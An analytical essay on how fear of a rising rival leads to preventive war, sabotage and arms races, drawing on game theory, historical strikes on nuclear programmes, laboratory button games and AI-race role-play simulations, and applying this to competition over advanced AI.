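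In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each side 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once, so both prefer peace. He then adds a chance, known to both sides, that each will attack irrationally, perhaps by accident. If that chance is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back, and worrying about the other's worries doesn't change that. A side does better to strike first only if the other's chance of an irrational attack passes 50%, and then both attack for certain. This threshold is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so if that value were 0.9, any chance above 10% would be enough.

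In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, a small doubt can spread until everyone arms. The models differ because Schelling's two sides know each other's payoffs, so neither has to wonder whether the other is reluctant enough to hold back.

Schelling found two ways the fear could still grow. In the first, the householder becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself. The second can happen without nervousness if warning systems are imperfect. A system that misses fewer real attacks will also raise more false alarms, and a false alarm may set off a real attack. When a worried side makes its system more sensitive, it increases the danger to its rival, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

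Wars that begin purely for this reason seem to be rare. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) compares the problem to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repeated dealings do not help, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate. But Fearon did not find leaders reasoning like gunslingers even in July 1914, when many had extreme views about the advantage of striking first. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought the advantage of striking first made other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

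### Why a rising side cannot promise restraint

Fearon thought prevention was the more common motive. War harms both sides, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer. But a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the settlement later. This is known as the commitment problem. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it will be worthless once the balance of power has shifted.

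This differs somewhat from the security dilemma because in Fearon's model both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and the rising state may have no plan to attack anyone. The declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It fears domination rather than invasion, so a sincere statement of peaceful intentions doesn't help.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 per period. Each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war would get the whole stream. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, but only 0.1 from the next period on. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.

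If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole stake this period, worth 1. From the next period on, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0, so the rival can take everything without resistance. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the declining state fights now.

Both sides would have preferred a permanent deal giving the declining state 55% of the stake. That deal would be worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to the rising state, which could expect only 3 from a war now if it too would lose 1 by fighting. But in the next period the rising state could take the declining state's 55%, and nobody could stop it.

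| | War costs 1 | War costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight now** | 5 | 0 |
| **Wait** | at most 1 | at most 1 |

If the losses from war are 6, as they might be when the other side can retaliate with nuclear weapons, fighting is worth nothing and the declining state waits. With these numbers, it switches from attacking to waiting when the losses reach 5, or half of everything at stake. The declining state still has reason to fear its rival, though, because the rival can take everything from the next period on.

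The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten steps of 0.05, waiting would be worth up to 5.05 at the start and fighting only 5. A peaceful deal would then be possible, because the rising state could make up for each small loss as it happened. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition: bargaining fails when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides save by not fighting.

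Powell shows that preemption is a version of the same problem. A side that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so, which suddenly shifts power toward the rival. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, no settlement is stable once attacking rather than being attacked raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

Concessions can also cause the problem if they make the rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The result was a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. Advanced computer chips would raise the same difficulty in a bargain over AI, since whoever received them would be stronger at the next negotiation.

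In these models, economic growth rarely shifts power fast enough to cause a war. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to build weapons. If the rival can see such a decision, the threat of attack is enough to prevent it. War becomes a danger when the rival can't see it, because one side may build in secret and the other may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

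### What threatened states have done

Germany in 1914 is the best-known case. Its leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do, especially in the Balkans, where it could weaken Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to leave the Balkans alone, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever its leaders had intended in 1914.

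The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that German leaders wanted a major war while they could still win it, and steered the crisis so that Russia would get the blame. Fearon's earlier account of the crisis gives reasons to doubt this. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that Britain and France might back Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing. Both men seem to have hoped that Russia would back down and that Britain and France would stay out. But Bethmann Hollweg was trying hard not to make Germany look like the aggressor, so what he said is not always a good guide to what he wanted. It seems safer to conclude, as Fearon does, that fear of Russia's rise made Germany much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by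 itself.

After 1945 the United States was in almost the position of the declining state in the example. It alone had nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union would eventually get them. Some Americans proposed attacking first, both before and after the first Soviet test in 1949, but the United States never did. NSC-68, an official strategy review from 1950, rejected the idea. President Dwight Eisenhower returned to it in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, which Powell quotes. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some kind of dictatorship, and wondered whether its duty to future generations might be to start the war at the best moment. This motive differs slightly from the one in Fearon's model, because the attacker hopes to avoid the cost of indefinite deterrence.

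The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John F. Kennedy just as much. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy's options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons on Chinese facilities. American officials decided that the military toll would be too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Eight years later Richard Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations, so Kennedy's fears look exaggerated in hindsight.

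In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the reactor at the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The attack fits the worked example well because Israel expected a very large shift in power, a single raid could stop or at least delay it, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

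It is less clear how much the raid achieved. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq continued it. Ten years later the United States did not know where all the facilities were, so some survived the 1991 Gulf War.

Governments consider attacking other countries' nuclear programmes much more often than they do it, at least in peacetime. Fuhrmann finds more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons, but most were part of wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann's chapter also describes about ten pairs of countries in which one seriously discussed attacking the other's programme but did not do so. Indira Gandhi approved a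 raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but it was called off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation.

The count is out of date, because Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than newspapers suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The attack contradicts their forecast more than their reasoning, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile and air strikes by 2025.

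The expected harm from a war may matter less in practice than it does in the worked example. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deterred attacks. States accepted both risks if they felt threatened enough. This does not fit well with the American decisions on China or India's on Pakistan. One explanation is that most of the targets could retaliate only with conventional weapons. Attacks on countries that already had the bomb are much rarer. The only one in Fuhrmann's survey took place during a war in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed it by a wide margin.

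### The Thucydides Trap

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. He called this pattern the Thucydides Trap and asked whether the United States and China could escape it.

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases shouldn't be read as a 75% chance of war. Critics have objected to his choice of cases, since a list of history's great rivalries will tend to include the ones that led to great wars. The sample is also so small that adding or removing two or three cases would change the proportion a good deal.

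The count also doesn't show who was afraid of whom, which is a more serious problem for using it as evidence about fear. Allison lists 1914 as a case of a rising Germany threatening Britain, but in Fearon's and Copeland's accounts, Germany feared Russia. Allison also counts Japan in 1941 as a rising power, although its economy was far smaller than America's and it attacked partly because it expected its position to get worse. Both wars may well have had preventive motives, but not the ones the count suggests.

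The two cases on the list from after 1945 both ended without war, as we would expect from the worked example once war becomes extremely destructive. But one of them is the rise of reunified Germany inside the European Union, where hardly anyone expected a war. That leaves only the Cold War as evidence for this effect.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

AI could cause the kind of shift in power that makes a commitment problem dangerous. If one country's AI systems began improving themselves quickly, its rival's chance of winning a war might fall from fairly good to almost zero within months, and stay there. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant.

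Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or by stopping practically every weapon the rival launched. He thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

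A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the probability of success. The defender could also make the attack harder with inexpensive measures such as decoys. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Hacking might disable a rival's command system, but probably only for a while, and the rival could guard against it by isolating its systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed code tables.

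Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that could not get its missiles through might smuggle in small bombs instead, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. He admits that none of this would help if AI could control the minds of a country's generals, but he considers that fanciful.

If Fearon is right, even a country that AI had made very rich could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. His example is North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. So in the worked example, a secure nuclear arsenal makes attacking a rising rival more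 dangerous. It also limits how much that rival can take later, which makes waiting less frightening.

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced, and compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubt that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because a threat that is hard to conceive of may still be likely. Fearon would presumably reply that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats and no defence against any of them. He has the better argument about AI systems that recognisably extend present ones, since he can name a countermeasure for each method of attack. His list is less reassuring against a superintelligence that outclassed its makers in every way, because it contains only the methods people have thought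 of.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects that the other is tempted to go first. Schelling's burglary example involves the same mutual suspicion, and AI could make it worse if it made warning systems more sensitive without making them more accurate.

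### Sabotage, war or a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its frightened rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by spying on it, then corrupt its training runs or attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to win a race. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists to some extent. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

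The idea has some historical support. Sabotage is usually cheaper than war and easier to deny, and states have used it against nuclear programmes since the Second World War. The Allies sent commandos and then bombers to attack the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme, and finally sank a ferry that was carrying the heavy water away. An article from Georgia Tech reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes.

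But sabotage tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The bombing raid on the Norwegian plant in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. That might be enough in a close race for AI, but the saboteur would probably have to keep going, and each new attempt would risk discovery and retaliation.

Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage could deter rivals. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed changes the proposal would need. One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack on a city is unmistakable, while a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better office assistant. Rivals therefore have no obvious line to enforce. Debs and Monteiro's argument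 implies that the threat of sabotage may keep rivals from building superintelligence if each can see what the other is building. If they can't, each has a reason to build in secret and to attack on suspicion. Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, which makes the next attack harder to deter.

Open attacks on AI projects seem less likely than sabotage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons, drawing in part on a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although this makes war less likely only until they start to take it seriously.

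Rendall and colleagues point out, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this most likely if the rival's AI had evidently begun to improve itself rapidly. But by the time a government had enough evidence to justify an attack, it might have very little time left to carry one out. A war could also start over another dispute, such as one over Taiwan, which would be harder to settle if one side thought it was about to lose the AI race.

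So fear of domination can lead a government to race, but it can also lead to sabotage or war. A government that thinks it can catch up has a good reason to race, as long as its rival cannot easily wreck the attempt. One that is too far behind to catch up gains little from racing, and sabotage may look like its best chance. It might consider open war if it expected to lose nearly everything by waiting, thought an attack would work and did not expect unbearable retaliation. Israel met all three conditions when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but neither the United States nor China clearly meets the last two today.

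A government can also race and sabotage at the same time, and sabotage may make the race harder to stop. Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran learnt from the raids on Iraq and Syria to spread its nuclear facilities over many sites. An AI developer that feared sabotage might spread out its computers too, or hide them. Its next project would then be harder to attack but also harder to inspect, and an agreement to stop racing would need inspections.

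## Experiments and simulations on striking first out of fear

Experiments can remove the fear from a conflict and test whether people still attack, which historians cannot do with a real crisis. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game for this purpose. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a red button on the screen. If neither presses it within 60 seconds, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and cannot strike back. Attacking never earns money, so players have no reason to do it out of greed.

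When both players had a working button, almost half pressed it. In another version only one player's button worked, so that player had nothing to fear, and one in 26 pressed it. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, explain that this rules out spite as the main motive, because a spiteful player would have attacked a defenceless opponent too. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the role of fear, since some people probably feel worse about robbing a helpless person.

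A player who cares only about money, and is as quick as the opponent, should attack if the chance that the other will attack is above 18%. Judging by the one-button version, only about 4% of players were spiteful, so nobody should have attacked for fear of spite alone. But the other player may also be afraid. Schelling thought such fears would mostly not build up between careful calculators who knew each other's payoffs. In this game they did build up, and they were justified, because almost half of the opponents were about to attack.

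Mifune and colleagues repeated the two-button game in 2017 with 176 students at Hokkaido University. They sorted the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, gave each player 1,000 yen, and cut the victim's loss to 500 yen. 19% attacked, and students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. The rates were also similar in the 2013 experiment, at 29% within the group and 32% outside it. So an arbitrary group label does not seem to make people attack.

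### Groups, nations and moods

Governments and companies decide as groups, and psychologists have often found groups more competitive than individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play the button game alone or in teams of three. The researchers expected people to attack more when facing a team, but this did not happen. About 40% of individuals attacked other individuals, and teams attacked other teams at almost the same rate. Only teams facing one person differed, attacking about twice as often.

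This is odd, because the team looks like the stronger side. But a successful strike on the team cost each of its three members 400 yen, so a lone attacker could destroy 1,200 yen while the team could destroy only 400. The team may also have mistakenly expected a lone opponent to be likely to strike out of fear. Individuals facing a team attacked no more often than individuals facing each other.

In contests between groups, *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) found that wanting to protect their own group led people to attack a threatening group first, and that removing the threat produced complete peace. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) had more mixed results. In the first of its three group experiments, the possibility of attack made players more fearful and more hopeful but didn't change their behaviour. It did change their behaviour in the later experiments,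 which added punishment or a leader to make the groups more lifelike.

Real nationalities can affect how often people attack, even if groups based on taste in painters do not. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each played against someone from each of the three countries. The Americans could keep 14 dollars if nobody attacked. An attacker kept 12 and the victim got nothing. The other students played for similar proportions in their own currencies. Chinese students attacked Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Japanese students attacked Chinese players 25 points more often than other Japanese. Both groups also attacked Americans 11 or 12 points more often than they attacked their compatriots. The American students treated all three nationalities alike.

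In all three countries, students who expected more attacks were more likely to attack. But they often attacked less than they expected others to. The Americans, for example, expected about half of their opponents to strike, although their payoffs favored striking first whenever the chance of being attacked was above 25%. Jing and colleagues suspect that fairness and moral scruples held some players back.

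They also cite contests by De Dreu and colleagues as evidence that people are more willing to defend their own group than to attack another unprovoked. In these contests, one group can only attack and the other can only defend. People tend to spend less on attack than on defence, and attacks often fail. This reluctance to attack gives less protection in the button game, where a player can defend himself only by attacking.

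Nir Halevy, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, tested whether feeling afraid makes people attack first. Chipman (2017) describes the results in *The Value of Hope*. Players Halevy had put in a fearful mood attacked 49% of the time, about as often as the control group (50%) and players he had made happy (51%). Those he had made hopeful attacked only 31% of the time. But players did attack more often when Halevy raised the actual risk of being attacked. The belief that the other side may attack therefore seems to matter more than a fearful mood. That would fit the theory, which concerns what groups expect their rivals to do.

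The table compares the versions of the game whose payoffs are all known. Assuming both players are equally fast, a player who cares only about money should strike if the chance of being attacked is higher than the figure in the fourth column.

| Version | Payoff if nobody attacks | Payoffs to attacker and victim | Strike if risk is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,400 and 500 | 18% | almost half |
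| Mifune and colleagues, 2016, one against one | 500 yen | 400 and 100 | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 yen | 900 and 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Halevy's control group, in Chipman | $3 | $2.50 and $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

The attack rates do not follow the thresholds closely. Two versions with the same threshold produced rates of 19% and 50%, so the players' expectations of each other must have mattered a good deal. Treating any of these percentages as a constant of human nature would be unwise.

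Fear may also affect people differently depending on what they already want. In *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity*, Halevy (2023) argues that fear can push people who seek power to act dominantly rather than compassionately. If that is true of leaders, fear and ambition may strengthen each other, and it could be hard to tell which is causing a race.

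### When players can arm first

The button game has no arms race because everyone starts with the only weapon. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, came closer to one by letting two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, one could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all past earnings and most future ones and could not retaliate. They compared several versions of the game to separate spite from fear of the other player's spite, and found strong fear but no pure spite. As many as 80% of players struck.

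Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) then added weapons in *Arms Races and Conflict*. They recruited 228 Australian students, who earned two or three dollars a round from lotteries and could spend one dollar per round on a "rocket", which the students knew as a token. For another $1.50, a player with more rockets than the opponent could wipe out the opponent's earnings so far and 90% of those to come. A strike by the player with fewer rockets destroyed only that player's own earnings, and a strike when both had the same number destroyed both players' earnings. Since neither rockets nor strikes earned anything, two players who cared only about money and knew this of each other should never have bought a rocket.

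Players bought an average of about seven rockets each, out of a possible twelve. The experiment is probably the best laboratory evidence for the theory's step from fear to racing, because players built up their strength over time instead of only deciding whether to attack. In 12 of the 29 pairs in the basic version, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither got ahead, and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually at once.

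| Version | Number of pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| The same head start, with trade | 26 | 27% |

Even a small head start made strikes more common. Most strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket, while most of the pairs that stayed at peace despite the head start had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A narrow lead may be more dangerous than a wide one because the leader fears losing it, but this comparison is weaker evidence for that than it seems, since nine of the leaders struck in the first round, before a wider gap could open.

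Hiding the arsenals made strikes much rarer, although players bought about as many rockets as before. This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro's argument that secret weapons programmes make war more likely. The two probably differ because a player who misjudged a hidden arsenal destroyed himself. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project on mistaken suspicion would usually suffer less.

Some players may have struck to save money rather than out of fear. If the opponent was going to keep buying rockets, a single strike cost less than matching the next two. Eisenhower similarly worried about the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to protect, which looks more like spite.

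### What makes players hold back

The surest way to prevent attacks in these games is to take away the other side's ability to attack, as in the one-button version. Equal arsenals also worked in the rocket game, at least when both players could see them, because a strike would have destroyed both. But keeping the peace this way was expensive, since a player who bought a rocket every round spent $12 and the average student went home with about $31.

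Trade also reduced strikes, from 70% of pairs to 27%, although players bought about as many rockets as they did without it. In the trading version of the rocket game, the two players could split seven dollars each round if they agreed on the shares. Otherwise, each got only the two or three dollars from the lottery. A strike ended the trading permanently. Players nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares.

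A purely defensive option also appealed to many attackers. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, students who had pressed the red button could switch to a blue one, which protected them at a small and equal cost to both players. More than half switched, whichever nationality they faced. Only 15% of the Chinese students insisted on the red button against a Japanese player, and 24% of the Japanese did so against a Chinese player. Most attackers wanted safety, though a minority were content to ruin the other player. Superintelligence probably offers no comparable way to protect oneself without attacking.

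The button game does not test Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that talk can prevent an arms race, because players could not talk to their opponents. Trust seems to help even without talk. Abbink and de Haan found that trust reduced hostility, and Halevy's players attacked less after thinking about what makes them trust other people.

### From students to governments

A student with 1,500 yen is in a very different situation from a government with nuclear weapons. Jing and colleagues think the same psychology probably affects leaders, who grew up in the same societies as everyone else. According to Chipman, however, Halevy expects his results to apply better to everyday relationships than to governments and armies, whose procedures may override passing emotions.

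However, deliberation does not necessarily remove the fear. The players in the 2016 team experiment had five minutes to decide, and the teams discussed the choice among themselves. Those who had decided to attack typically pressed the button about half a second after it became active, because they were carrying out a plan rather than panicking.

A larger problem is that attacking in these games is cheap and reliable. In the 2013 version, a player could remove all danger for a fifteenth of his money, with no chance of a longer war. Real attacks on nuclear programmes have rarely been so easy, so we cannot infer from students' attack rates how often governments would strike. The games do show that people with nothing to gain may attack because they fear being attacked, so aggression is not always evidence of a wish for conquest.

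The games also leave out the prize, since nobody in the button game becomes richer by winning, while the first group to build superintelligence might gain almost everything. Fear was the main motive in the experiments partly because their designers had removed other motives. It is unclear whether fear would still be the main motive if there were a large prize.

### Playing out the race to advanced AI

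In role-playing exercises, players again have a prize to compete for. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and research projects without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep their own secret. They are trying to reach "radically transformative AI", the game's term for roughly AGI, and a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

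When research was public, the players acting as companies almost always raced each other, and in most games those acting as governments competed through the companies, with funding or partnerships. In a large minority of games, the governments also tried to nationalise the companies. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI risk, and those playing companies often lectured governments on it.

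This game is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because its designers built it to resemble a race and gave each team conditions for victory, so players were likely to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also attribute the temptation to race mainly to the money, power and control that advanced AI could bring, and pursuing these reflects ambition at least as much as fear.

The losing side's actions are more informative. In quite a few games, the side in second place could no longer win by racing and attacked to stop the leader from finishing, often with a cyber operation. In a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. The theory of preventive war would predict such attacks. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI.

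They also noticed that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. In the rocket experiment, secrecy had the opposite effect. A failed cyberattack in the role-play did not destroy the attacker, so secrecy frightened rivals without deterring them from striking.

Unlike the students in the button experiment, these players could negotiate, but it helped less than one might hope. They often waited until the end of the game, when too little time remained to find terms both governments could accept. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those that did, at least one team usually cheated. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each government's autonomy, whatever its ideology, so that the players have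 some assurance that the winner will not dominate them.

The players were better informed than most experimental subjects. In at least ten of the sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and four sessions were for AI companies. But the players came largely from circles already interested in AI risk, and the three facilitators who supplied the observations had also designed the game and decided what happened when players tried something unexpected. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so words such as "most" and "quite a few" are impressions rather than counts. Losing a war in a game also does players no real harm, which probably makes them more willing to start one.

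Some newer simulations have no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three AI models played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Some of the scenarios were built around fear of a first strike. Tournaments like this are useful for learning how a government's AI adviser might behave, but they are a poor substitute for studying frightened officials because a model has no country to lose.

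### Describing a rival as a competitor

How a rivalry is described may also affect how people respond to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use the idea of an AI race with China to resist regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Such statements don't show whether the idea persuades anyone. To test that, an experimenter would have to describe AI as a contest with China to one randomly chosen group of people but not to another, and then ask both groups about regulation.

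Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two real CNN interviews, which presented economic relations with China as either mostly beneficial or mostly harmful, and then had them play the button game. After the negative interview, the Americans attacked Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players. After the positive one, the difference was only 3 points, which could easily have been chance. The evidence that the interviews caused the change is fairly weak (p = 0.067), and the game measured willingness to take a stranger's money rather than support for faster AI development.

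The negative interview also made viewers angrier about China's rise, and this anger statistically accounted for the extra attacks. The interview did not measurably reduce their trust in the Chinese people or government. So it may have increased attacks more by making Americans resent China than by making them fear it.

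## Whether groups that were once victims become attackers

When Chinese and Japanese students played the button game, they attacked each other more often than they attacked Americans. Memories of Japan's invasion of China in the 1930s may partly explain the Chinese students' behaviour. But a memory of being the victim can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese students, whose country had invaded, were at least as hostile.

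In theory, a remembered harm can lead to an attack in four steps. A group that was once massacred or ruled by another thinks it could easily happen again. Its politicians, teachers and journalists keep the memory vivid. Then the other group does something ambiguous, such as replacing the local police, which people take as preparation for another massacre. Attacking first then feels like self-defence.

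Some of this is reasonable, because what a neighbour did last time is evidence of what it might do again, and ignoring that evidence could be a fatal mistake. But the evidence is often old, and most of the people it describes may be dead.

### How a small chance of massacre can win support for violence

When a multi-ethnic state collapses, its ethnic groups have to protect themselves, much as countries do. Posen (1993), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, argued that such groups find it particularly hard to tell whether their neighbours are dangerous. The groups have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends mostly on how many people will fight and how hard. A neighbour's flags and patriotic songs may be meant only to celebrate independence, but they are also evidence that it could raise a determined army.

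People guess what the neighbour would do with that army by asking how the neighbour behaved the last time nobody restrained it. Posen thought they would probably believe it had behaved worse than it did. The old regime had probably suppressed or distorted the history of past conflicts, so families passed it on by word of mouth and exaggerated it over time. Neither group knew what the other's families were saying. Politicians competing for power then used the stories in speeches to stir people up. Each group assumes the worst and tries to strengthen its own solidarity, which alarms the other.

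A group may think that only a quick invasion can save members who live in scattered villages surrounded by another group. A few armed fanatics can also drive large numbers of civilians from their homes, and raids like these seem to confirm the other side's fears. Posen adds that United Nations peacekeeping can make attacking more tempting, because a ceasefire usually lets the winning side keep what it has taken.

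Posen expected national feeling to matter less between groups with nuclear weapons, since solidarity doesn't help anyone destroy a nuclear arsenal. Solidarity wouldn't help much in building superintelligence either. But memories of past attacks could still affect how a government judges its rival's intentions.

*The Rationality of Fear* (Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, 1999) argues that ordinary people may support a violent leader without thinking a massacre is likely. To use invented numbers, suppose that supporting the leader does a person 5 units of harm, that being caught unprepared by a massacre would do 100, and that fighting would prevent the massacre. Supporting the leader is then worthwhile if the chance of a massacre is above 5%.

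Now suppose the other group purges the police, and that a group planning a massacre is three times as likely to do this as a peaceful one. Someone who started with an estimate of 1% should raise it to about 3%, and would still oppose the leader. Someone whose family stories led them to start at 2% should raise it to nearly 6%, and would support him. A second purge would take the first person to about 8%. In this example, the family's memory reduces the number of purges needed to win a person's support from two to one. The same arithmetic applies to any very large loss, including domination by a rival with superintelligence.

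De Figueiredo and Weingast thought leaders acted out of ambition rather than fear. A leader who is about to lose power anyway has little to lose from a war, and it might keep him in power. He can provoke the other group into doing something alarming, and his followers, who may not be able to tell who started it, then act out of fear.

### Croatia in 1990 and 1991

Posen's main example is Yugoslavia. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany put a Croatian fascist movement, the Ustashe, in power in Croatia, and it murdered huge numbers of Serb civilians. By Posen's figures, nearly 500,000 Serbs died, some of them killed by the Germans, and about 200,000 Croats died, many of them killed by Serb nationalists called Chetniks. Croats also remembered 1971, when the Communist authorities purged Croatian leaders who wanted more autonomy.

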